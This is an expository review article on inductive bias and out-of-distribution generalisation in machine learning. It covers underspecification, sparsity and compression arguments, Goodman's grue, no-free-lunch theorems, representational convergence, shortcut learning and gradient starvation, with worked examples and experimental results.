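# Inductive bias and out-of-distribution generalisation: which features learners prefer when the training data do not decide

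## What training data leave undecided

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the design of a neural network, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, the random values those weights start from, or a preference that an engineer adds on purpose. The choice makes little difference on inputs like those in the training set, where the competing rules agree, but it matters on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, such as photographs from a new camera or patients from another country.

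In the usual setting, a learner receives example inputs with their correct labels and returns a rule that assigns a label to any input. The examples come from a training distribution, which produces some inputs often, some rarely and some never. The set of inputs it can produce is its support. Nearly all practical training is a form of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), in which the learner adjusts its rule to make the average error, or loss, on the pooled training data as low as it can. Developers then check the rule on fresh examples from the same distribution. A theorem from the 1980s justifies this check. It shows that, given enough examples, any rule that fits them all will very probably be right on nearly all new inputs from that distribution, but it does not apply to inputs from elsewhere.

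*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. In every training photo, the top-left pixel is red. A new photo has a yellow top-left pixel. The rule "cat" fits the training data, but so does "cat XOR yellow pixel", which is true when exactly one of the two holds (XOR stands for "exclusive or").

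| Photo | Occurs in training? | Answer under "cat" | Answer under "cat XOR yellow pixel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red pixel | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | No | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | No | Dog | Cat |

Both rules have zero training loss, and a million more red-pixel photos would leave both at zero. Such a training set is ambiguous, meaning that two or more rules fit it equally well but give different answers on inputs outside it. Aaronson and colleagues grant that nobody expects a real network to call cats dogs because of one pixel. But a network can represent the two rules almost equally easily, so its expected success also needs an explanation, which the training data cannot provide.

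Training data can rule out a wrong rule only if the support of the training distribution includes inputs on which the rule fails. If one training photo in a hundred had a yellow pixel, "cat XOR yellow pixel" would be wrong on that 1%, and enough data would rule it out. Aaronson and colleagues measure this with a coverage ratio, ρ. It is the lowest ratio of training probability to test probability among all sets of inputs that make up at least a fraction ε of the test distribution. If ρ is 0.1, a mistake that affects 5% of test inputs must affect at least 0.5% of training inputs, and the learner needs somewhat more than ten times as many examples to catch it. If every test photo has a yellow pixel and no training photo does, ρ is zero, and no number of examples guarantees that the learner will catch the mistake. The right answer on yellow-pixel photos is then not identifiable in the statistical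 sense, because the training distribution does not uniquely determine it, so even unlimited data would not reveal it.

### Three gaps in a training set

The red pixel stays constant in training and varies later. A constant feature predicts nothing by itself, so training does not favour relying on it, but the training data also contain no evidence against a rule that does.

If every cat photo instead has a red pixel and every dog photo a yellow one, "cat" and "red pixel" are both perfect rules in training, but their predictions differ on a cat photo with a yellow pixel. A similar problem arises in genetics. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so it is hard to tell a variant that causes a trait from one that is only inherited with it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used British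 health records to build 1,000 linear predictors of the pressure inside the eye. Researchers commonly sort variants into clusters and keep one from each, and the 1,000 predictors differed only in which variants were kept. They all did about equally well on British participants. Their accuracy varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British", and their ranking on the British test set only weakly matched their ranking on the non-British one (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical order).

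Values beyond the training range leave another gap. If all the training photos date from daytime, the learner has seen brightness vary, but only over an interval, and something other than the data must settle how the rule continues into the dark. An epidemic forecast shows how bad this can get even when the forecaster has exactly the right model. In the textbook model that D'Amour and colleagues examine, infections I in a population of N grow at the rate

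dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where S is the number of people still susceptible, β the transmission rate and D the number of days for which a patient stays infectious. Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. The early case counts therefore pin down the difference β − 1/D and hardly anything else. A disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 grows at 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 20. Run the model forward from a handful of cases and the share of the population infected at the peak comes to about 3% for the first disease and 58% for the second. Which forecast comes out depends on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happens to start. Epidemiologists close the gap with outside knowledge, for example by studying how long patients carry the virus.

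### When the shortcut fits better

A different kind of failure can look similar. Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a worrying lesion with ink, and Winkler and co-workers reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on such marks. D'Amour and colleagues explain that the doctor may have known things the photo does not show, so the ink carries information about the diagnosis that the rest of the image lacks. The predictor with the lowest possible loss therefore has to use the ink. In the clinic, however, the predictor would run before a doctor had drawn any marks.

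The photo example needs only a small change to match. Let some photos be so blurred that the animal's shape gives the right label 95% of the time, and let the pixel colour match the label 99% of the time. Going by the pixel is now the better rule, on the training distribution, and more data from that distribution will only confirm it. Nothing is undecided. To get the intended rule, a developer has to accept a worse fit or change the data, whereas in a truly ambiguous training set the intended rule costs nothing in accuracy. (The average also hides the damage. A model that goes by the pixel scores 99% overall and 0% on the rare photos where pixel and animal disagree, which is why researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup of the test data where the model does worst.)

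D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They also propose a way to distinguish this from the ink-mark problem. If the training data favour a shortcut, repeated training runs should produce the same defect. If the data don't favour one predictor over another, arbitrary details may determine which one training returns, so runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices) should behave differently on new kinds of input.

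In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained on the labelled photos in ImageNet, with only the random seed changed. Their accuracy on ordinary test photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. For a larger model pre-trained on far more data, the spread also grew, from about 0.1 points on ordinary photos to 1.9 on photos with altered contrast. When the photos' brightness was changed instead, the spread among the ResNet-50 copies was only 0.3 points.

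Language models showed the same pattern. The team fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but on sentences designed to expose gender stereotypes about jobs, the correlation between gender bias in the models' answers and real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The grammar of those sentences was enough to determine the right answer, so the task did not require stereotypes.

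These results show that real training procedures leave practically important behaviour undetermined, but not that the random seed determines most of it. All 50 ResNets lost about 56 points on the pixelated photos, and the spread of 2.4 points between them is small by comparison. Models that share an architecture and a training method also share most of their inductive bias, so when the data leave a behaviour undecided, they can all get it wrong in the same way. Disagreement between seeds is therefore good evidence that the data leave something undecided, but agreement is only weak evidence that they do not. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as a conservative indicator.

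### Causal, invariant and spurious features

So far "the intended feature" has meant whatever feature the developer had in mind. The literature has more exact terms, and a small causal graph helps distinguish them. In this version of the example, the photos come from several animal shelters, and each comes with a note of the species of the animal's mother. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second.

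```
mother's species --> species (the label) --> ear shape
                              |
                              v
        shelter -------> camera used -------> pixel colour
```

The mother's species is a causal feature: a direct cause of the quantity predicted. Pixel colour is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training through a relation that changes elsewhere. One shelter photographs its cats with a faulty camera that leaves a red pixel, and another uses that camera for its dogs. A rule that relies on a spurious feature and fits the training data is a shortcut. (The pixel that is always red does not qualify as spurious, because it predicts nothing in training.)

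Each shelter is an environment, a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. The mother's species is invariant, and so is ear shape if we assume for simplicity that all cats have one ear shape and all dogs another. But an invariant feature need not be a cause of the label. Ear shape is an effect of species, so surgery on a dog's ears would leave it a dog.

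Whether a feature counts as invariant depends on which environments are available. If all the shelters happened to use the faulty camera for cats, pixel colour would count as invariant too. When the feature is an effect of the label, it also depends on which relation has to stay the same. Suppose all cats and one dog in ten have pointed ears. In a shelter where half the animals are cats, 91% of the animals with pointed ears are cats; in a shelter where one animal in ten is a cat, the figure is 53%. The probability that an animal with pointed ears is a cat differs between the shelters, even though the share of each species with pointed ears is the same.

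A network can represent a feature without using it. It represents a feature if the feature's value can be read off its internal activity, which researchers usually test by training a small separate classifier, called a probe, on that activity. It uses a feature if changing that feature while holding the rest of the input fixed changes its answer. For example, a network may represent ear shape in its inner layers but still answer by pixel colour. To answer by ear shape instead, this network needs a different final step, whereas a network that doesn't represent ear shape has to learn it from scratch. Beyond useful features, some researchers hope for a true representation, meaning internal variables that correspond to those of the process that generated the data. In this example, those would be separate variables for species, ears and camera.

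Testing whether a model uses a feature requires inputs that differ in that feature. D'Amour and colleagues describe evaluations that use sets of inputs identical except for one edit. Turning the red pixel yellow would reveal that a model had learned "cat XOR yellow pixel", but tests using only red-pixel photos could not reveal it.

### Why some bias is unavoidable

Simplicity bias, a tendency to choose rules that are simple by some stated measure, is an obvious answer to the pixel puzzle, since "cat" seems the simpler rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a problem with this kind of answer in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives his definition of "grue": a thing is grue if someone examines it before a future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence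 therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but they predict different colours for the first emerald examined after t.

"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman's answer was to add a partner word, "bleen", with the colours swapped. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" needs a date, because it means grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The photos can be redescribed in the same way. A picture is a "cog" if it shows a cat with a red pixel or a dog with a yellow one. A learner whose basic vocabulary contains "cog" can state the "cog" rule briefly but needs a contrived definition for "cat". So simplicity can decide between rules that fit the data equally well only after something has fixed the language in which to measure it. Goodman's own solution was that people rightly favour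 well-entrenched words, the ones they have often used in past predictions. That is a fair description of how people choose, but it gives no assurance that the next emerald will match the prediction. Becker (1977), in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*, supplied a general argument that Goodman had left out, showing that without some test of which generalisations are law-like, any body of data can "confirm" any prediction.

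The no-free-lunch theorems make a related point by counting rules. The table above has four kinds of photo with two possible answers each, so there are 16 possible rules. Training fixes the answers for the two red-pixel rows, which leaves four rules. For a cat with a yellow pixel, two of these answer "cat" and two answer "dog". In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show that with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs observed, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data, and exactly 1/k of those rules give each label at any unobserved input. A learner that gave all rules equal weight would therefore never do better than chance on an unseen input. Wolpert's 1996 theorems also count errors only on points outside the training set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) discusses this choice.

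Experience cannot create the bias from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies when each past problem is treated as a data point, so past problems leave every possibility open for the next one. They illustrate this with a population of creatures that survive only by computing the right answer each day. If the creatures' rules start out as a uniform sample of all possible rules, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can sharpen a preference only if the starting population already has one.

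The usual objection to the no-free-lunch theorems is that nobody believes all rules are equally likely. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks are well matched to it. This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a verdict on machine learning, but their narrower consequence still holds, that the match has to come from somewhere other than the training set. We also cannot tell from a match across problems in general which of two tied features a particular network will rely on.

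Researchers disagree about what determines which features a learner prefers when the training data do not decide. Some expect a preference for simple rules, combined with scale and varied data, to lead learners to the true features, and Aaronson and colleagues prove a limited result of this kind for rules that depend on few features. Others read the evidence more pessimistically and think networks use whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn, intended or not. Advocates of invariance methods think ordinary training cannot be relied on to pick the right features, so developers must explicitly train models to use relations that stay stable across environments. Still others argue that ordinary training already learns the right features alongside the wrong ones, and that developers only need to select among them.

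## The view that simplicity and scale lead to the true features

Ordinary networks usually don't mistake a cat for a dog when one pixel changes colour. Optimists explain such successes by arguing that the world runs on fairly simple rules and that training favours such rules, more strongly as models and data grow. Their best support is a theorem about rules that use few features, an argument about compression, and measurements of how similar different models become as they improve.

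### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson and colleagues answer their pixel puzzle by counting the features each rule depends on. If each input is a list of n separate features, a rule is k-sparse when its answer depends on at most k of them. If the animal in the photo is one feature and the pixel colour another, "cat" depends on one feature and "cat XOR yellow pixel" on two. A learner that considers only 1-sparse rules therefore cannot return the XOR rule.

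Their theorem gives the number of training examples, m, that such a learner needs. Leaving out a constant and some logarithmic factors, it is

m ≈ (d + k log n) / ε.

Here ε is the share of test inputs that we allow the rule to get wrong, and d is the VC dimension of the rules one can build on any k features. VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs to which rules in the family can assign every possible combination of labels. The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, since there are at most nᵏ ways to pick k features out of n, and the logarithm of nᵏ is k log n. This term grows slowly with n. For a rule on ten features, going from a thousand candidate features to a million raises it only from about 69 to about 138.

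With that many examples, it is very likely that every k-sparse rule that fits them all has an error of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution, and also on any test distribution that meets one condition. Call the true rule f and the learned rule h. Take all the features that f or h uses. Their joint distribution has to be the same at test time as in training, while every other feature may change in any way whatever. The proof is short. Whether f and h disagree on an input depends only on the features that one of them uses, so if those features have the same distribution, the two rules disagree equally often in both places, and the learning theorem from the 1980s already limits how often they disagree in training. (A further version accepts an approximate match in exchange for more examples.)

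For the cat and dog photos with k = 1, the only rule that fits is "cat". The learned rule and the true rule then use the same single feature, so the condition requires only that cats and dogs occur in the same proportions as in training. It can hold even if every test photo has a yellow pixel.

Suppose the learner can now consider rules on two features. The XOR rule is again a candidate, and it fits the training data perfectly. Only the animal determines the right answer, but the XOR rule is wrong on every photo with a yellow pixel, however well the animals match. The theorem's condition therefore has to include the features of h. If the learner returns the XOR rule, the theorem still applies, but it covers only test sets in which the pixel stays red. The theorem shows which test sets are safe for whichever sparse rule the learner returns, but not that the learner will find the right rule.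 The preference for fewer features makes the range of safe test sets wide.

The same argument covers Goodman's emeralds. "Green" depends only on whether the stone is an emerald, while "grue" also depends on the date. But Goodman's reply applies here too, because the number of features a hypothesis depends on changes with what we take the features to be. Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience comes already divided into features, as it does into sights and sounds. That is less plausible for a photo, since no single pixel is the "cat" feature and the first layer of a network usually mixes all the pixels together.

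They therefore prove another version, in which a rule may depend on k directions in the space of inputs, where each direction is a weighted sum of features. Rotating the axes no longer changes the count. However, the search requirement now grows in proportion to n, the number of input features, and they show that this is unavoidable. With a million input features, the requirement is at least a million, compared with 138 before.

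The wider definition also admits the XOR rule. If cat is 1 and dog is 0, and yellow is 1 and red is 0, then "cat XOR yellow pixel" is true exactly when the two numbers add up to 1. Their sum is a single direction, so the XOR rule now counts as no more complex than "cat". Excluding it requires a limit on how a rule may use the sum, such as allowing only one cut-off. Making the measure of simplicity independent of the choice of axes therefore removes some of the preference that solved the puzzle.

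Ties are a harder problem for the sparsity argument. Suppose every cat photo has a red pixel and every dog photo a yellow one. The rules "cat" and "red pixel" both fit the training data and use one feature each, so sparsity cannot choose between them, though it can reject a needless extra feature. The theorem holds for both rules, but for "red pixel" it covers only test sets in which colour and animal remain tied, and the concern is about test sets in which they do not. If recognising a cat takes two features, such as ears and muzzle, a learner that prefers sparse rules will use the pixel instead.

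An optimist can reply that exact ties are rare, and that in ordinary data the harmful features are more often numerous and individually weak. A test by Aaronson and colleagues fits this reply. They trained a linear classifier on 711 columns of 2024 census data to predict whether a Californian earned more than $50,000, then applied it to Texans. A penalty on the size of the weights set many weights to exactly zero, and loosening the penalty brought more columns into use.

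| Columns in use (average) | Accuracy, held-out Californians | Accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Beyond about 100 columns, accuracy in California stays flat while accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points. A developer who looked only at Californian test data would have no reason to prefer the sparser model. However, the test covers only one pair of states and one kind of model, and Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. Adding the last 30 columns lowers accuracy in Texas by more than five points, which seems too much for 30 columns alone to explain. The same penalty also keeps the weights small, which probably accounts for part of the benefit.

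### Compression

Counting features is a crude measure of simplicity. A more general measure is the length, in bits, of a rule's shortest description, which gives optimists a better answer to the problem of ties.

Shorts, ice cream, sunburn and crowded beaches all become more common in hot weather. A model of ten such effects could store a separate link for each of the 45 pairs, or it could store one variable for the weather and ten links from it. Storing the pairs takes less space when there are only two effects, but much more when there are ten. A true mechanism accounts for many facts at once, so the more facts a model has to fit into a limited number of bits, the more space it saves by representing the mechanism. Training a language model creates this sort of pressure to compress, because its loss measures how many bits it would take to encode the training text with the model's predictions.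 On this argument, small models learn shallow correlations, and scale gets rid of them.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out both the strength of this reasoning and the place where it fails. They study an idealised learner that returns the shortest rule that fits all its training examples, a principle known as minimum description length (MDL). If the true rule takes L bits to describe and the learner sees n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new examples from the same distribution is at most

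(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, that comes to 0.7%. The bound has no term for how many other rules the learner could have returned. Yang and colleagues add a related calculation, in which a family of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the cost of learning. So a huge, flexible model pays very little for its flexibility, provided that it can express a short correct rule and that training finds short rules. (Solomonoff induction, which comes up later, takes the idea to its limit by considering every computer program.)

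However, the bound applies only to the training distribution. A rule shorter than the true one may also fit the training data, in which case the learner returns the wrong rule.

Their smallest example uses strings of zeros and ones. The correct answer is "yes" if a string consists of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones (written 0ⁿ1ⁿ). Suppose the training set contains all 31 strings of up to four characters, including the empty string. The correct answer is "yes" only for 01 and 0011. The rule "yes for 01 and 0011, no for everything else" fits all 31 strings but gives the wrong answer for 000111 and every longer string of the right form. Whether this list is shorter than the general rule depends on the language in which they are written, and Yang and colleagues claim only that it can be. An MDL learner picks the list when it is shorter.

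The optimist has a good reply, which is to train on longer strings. With every string of up to 20 characters, the list has ten entries and 110 characters, while the general rule stays the same length. A rule that checks the pattern but stops at length 20 also fits the data, but it is longer than the general rule because it has to state where to stop. So with enough variety in the data, compression does favour the true rule here, for the reason the argument gives.

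But more data of the same kind does not always help, as another of their examples shows. The inputs are rings of connected dots with two dots marked. In the "yes" cases, both marked dots lie on one ring, exactly opposite each other. In the "no" cases, there are two separate rings with one marked dot on each. The intended rule is "on the same ring and exactly opposite", but "there is a path between them" also fits and is usually simpler. More or larger rings of these two kinds will never contradict the simpler rule. Only a ring whose marked dots are not opposite each other would, and the training distribution contains none. Pressure to compress makes things worse here because it favours the shorter rule, which is the shortcut.

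Whether simplicity and scale lead to the true features then depends on whether the training data include cases where the shortcut fails. Optimists can argue from the variety of internet text, and for local regularities the argument seems right. A correlation that holds on one website fails on another, so a model that relied on it would have a higher training loss. The argument is weaker for a regularity that runs through the whole collection, such as the fact that somebody found all of the text worth writing down.

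Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers. One model used chain of thought, writing all its intermediate steps into one long text that it could read back in full. The other, a recursive model, started a fresh text for each subproblem and passed back only the result. They proved that a chain-of-thought model can carry out the recursive procedure with only a modest increase in size, so it could represent the right rule.

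Both models were almost perfect on expressions like those in training. On expressions whose working was 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the longest in training, the chain-of-thought model scored 24.5% and the recursive model 99.3%. To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned, the team planted shortcuts in six new training sets. In one, a value deep in the working always equalled the final answer. They then tested on expressions for which the shortcut gave the wrong result.

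| | Chain-of-thought model | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy while the shortcut holds | 99.7–100% | 90.3–100% |
| Accuracy once it breaks | 0.3–14.7% | 86.0–99.7% |
| Answers that match the broken shortcut | 69.7–99.3% | not reported |

The chain-of-thought model could express the right rule and fitted the data almost perfectly, but it still learned the shortcut nearly every time. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model will learn the right rule if it is large enough to express it. It is weaker evidence about large language models in general use. The networks had six layers, and the planted shortcuts never failed in training, so we can infer little from the experiment about how often a large and varied data set fits a shortcut as well as the right rule. The recursive model did better because its designers knew beforehand which parts of the text were irrelevant to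 each subproblem and hid them.

### Convergence between models

The remaining argument is about how networks represent their inputs. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. If models with different designs, trained on different data, end up with similar representations, they may all be approaching the structure of the world that produced the data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, much as the prisoners in Plato's cave might work out the real objects from their shadows.

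Their main reason is that every task a model has to solve rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that solves a thousand tasks than for one that solves ten. They add that a larger model is more likely to contain the best representation, if there is one, and that simplicity bias grows stronger with size, which keeps large models from learning complicated alternatives.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Picture a sequence of events, each of which has exactly one image and exactly one caption, with no two events sharing either. A common kind of training, contrastive learning, teaches a model to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs that do not. Huh and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best such model gives two observations a and b a similarity equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual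 information,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Images and captions correspond one to one with events, so these quantities are the same for images as for captions. An image model and a text model that never shared any data should therefore arrive at the same similarities.

In this argument, the models all learn the same table of which things occur together. If nearly all the cats in the world's photos appeared on sofas, every model would place cats near sofas in its representation. The "model of reality" is a model of the process that generates the observations, including any spurious relations that hold throughout them. Huh and colleagues accept something close to this when they discuss social bias. They expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, exaggerating them less but not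 eliminating them.

A shared representation also does not settle which feature a learner will use. Some tasks depend on the animal in the photo and others on the colours, so a general model will encode both. A classifier trained on top of it, using photos in which the animal and the colours predict the label equally well, could rely on either.

Huh and colleagues measured the similarity between models by comparing which items each model places close together. For each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, they found the ten images that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption, then counted the items that appeared in both lists. The score is the average fraction of the ten that the two lists share, so 1 means identical neighbours, and chance gives about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher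 with vision models, in a roughly linear trend, and the scores reached 0.16. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement plus noise, or poor agreement.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that greater width and depth can each make models look more alike when they are not, which is a reason to read the numbers cautiously. Many studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Wide networks represent each input as a long list of numbers, and even unrelated representations get a CKA score above zero, which rises with the length of the lists. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper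 networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the images, repeating the analysis many times, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall layout, and present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

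Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours agree in any detail. In a collection of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photo of a car may be the only other vehicles there. With millions of images, a vision model might pick cars in the same pose, and a language model captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million and kept the number of neighbours at ten, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Chance would give less than 0.000001, so the agreement is real. But when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the collection grew, which suggests that the models share broad categories and little else. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two vision models, did not show the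 same drop. The paper also reports that the tendency of better language models to score higher levels off for recent models.

This evidence gives good support to the claim that models share coarse categories, but not to the claim that they are approaching one detailed representation. Coarse agreement is enough for some purposes. For example, a representation that separates cats from dogs contains what the photo classifier needs.

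A high raw similarity score also does not show that training made models similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models with random weights had a CKA score of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones. Shared architecture may explain the high score for untrained models, and the width effect may explain some of it.

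*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores cannot show what shared representations are about. Suppose a number inside a network is high for cats and also for the sofas on which cats usually lie. It might represent cats, or it might represent cats and sofas alike, an ambiguity philosophers call the disjunction problem. Two networks with this same number would match perfectly in either case. The hypothesis therefore risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that researchers do not yet agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

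Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, dispute a more basic assumption, that good performance implies good representations. They use tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every input it can receive. One can draw each neuron's activity in the same way. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

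The networks produced matching pictures but represented them very differently. In the Picbreeder network, different parts handled different aspects of the picture, and changing one weight often changed one meaningful feature. The trained network had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with features that should be independent of them. They suspect that large models have the same defect, and that it harms them most where training data are sparse, because a principle stored in fragments may not carry over to a new case.

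This suspicion goes well beyond what the experiment shows. The two networks give the same output on every possible input, so neither generalises better, and the gap between them appears only when someone alters their weights. Learning one picture is also the opposite of the many-task training on which Huh and colleagues base their prediction, and Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain. But the result does show that a network can give all the right answers without having the right parts inside.

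*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) connects this to causation. Two representations can be equivalent on everything observed so far but differ in what they predict would happen if someone intervened. For example, two vision models might place all the same Wikipedia photos close together but respond differently when someone changes one pixel. A neighbour score computed on the original photos would be the same whether or not the models differed in this way.

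## The view that networks take the easiest feature

Optimists and pessimists agree that training favours simple rules, but disagree about whether the simple rules are the true ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many well-known failures of neural networks are instances of one problem, in which the network finds an easier way to fit the data than the one its developers intended. A network that recognises cows in ordinary photos may miss a cow on a beach, because grass was enough to pick out the cows in training. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions largely on how common pneumonia was there.

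In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the two classes: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

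The view is circular if "easiest" only means "whichever feature the network learned". Geirhos and colleagues say that how easy a feature is depends on the network's architecture, its training data, the loss and the optimisation procedure. They note, for instance, that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have used the position shortcut.

### A worked example with two features

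Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, (3, 1) when the label y is +1 and (−3, −1) when y is −1. The sign of either number gives the label, so there are two rules that classify every example correctly.

A linear classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results to get a score, and answers with the score's sign. Start with both weights at zero and train by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Here m is the margin, the score multiplied by y, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. Every training example has the same margin, m = 3w₁ + w₂, and a step of size η changes the weights by

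η · 1/(1 + eᵐ) · (3, 1).

Each step adds a multiple of (3, 1), so the weights are always (3c, c) for some number c that grows during training. The first feature contributes 3 × 3c = 9c to the margin and the second contributes c. The ratio is 9 to 1 because the feature with the larger value also gets the larger weight.

If the first feature changes sign at test time, an input with label +1 becomes (−3, 1). Its score is −9c + c = −8c, so the classifier gets it wrong. If the second feature changes sign instead, the score is 9c − c = 8c, and the classifier is still right. More examples of the same kind, longer training or a different step size would change c but not the ratio of the two weights.

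Changing the units does change the ratio. If the second feature is recorded in units a tenth as large, the training inputs become y·(3, 10), and the contributions become 9 to 100 in favour of the second feature. In this example, the "easy" feature is the one with the larger numerical values, which depend on the choice of units.

### Gradient starvation

The factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) in the update shows how learning one feature can hold back another. It is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to about 0.007 when the margin reaches 5. The weights then barely move, even if the classifier makes little use of the second feature. In the example, the margin is 10c, so it reaches 5 when the second weight is 0.5. If the second feature were the only one, its weight would have to reach 5 for the same margin.

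A stronger first feature makes this worse. With inputs y·(6, 1), the weights are (6c, c) and the margin is 37c, so the second weight is about 0.14 when the margin reaches 5. The classifier has learned less of the second feature, even though that feature predicts the label as well as before.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one version it describes, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them, and the network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one has already reduced the loss. Geirhos and colleagues point to something similar in animals. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal does too.

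Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. Write sᵢ for the strength of feature i, and zⱼ* for the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if making feature i stronger lowers the network's final response to feature j. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one under several assumptions. The task has two classes, and the loss is cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights. The network is so wide that its output stays close to a linear function of its weights throughout training. The two features also overlap slightly, so that learning one affects the other.

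In this theorem, a "feature" is one of the main directions in which the training examples vary, as the network represents them at the start of training. It need not be anything a person would name, such as colour or shape. The inputs in the worked example all lie on a single line, so by this definition the example has only one feature. It therefore illustrates the mechanism but is not a case of the theorem.

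Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the team shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, several standard kinds of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

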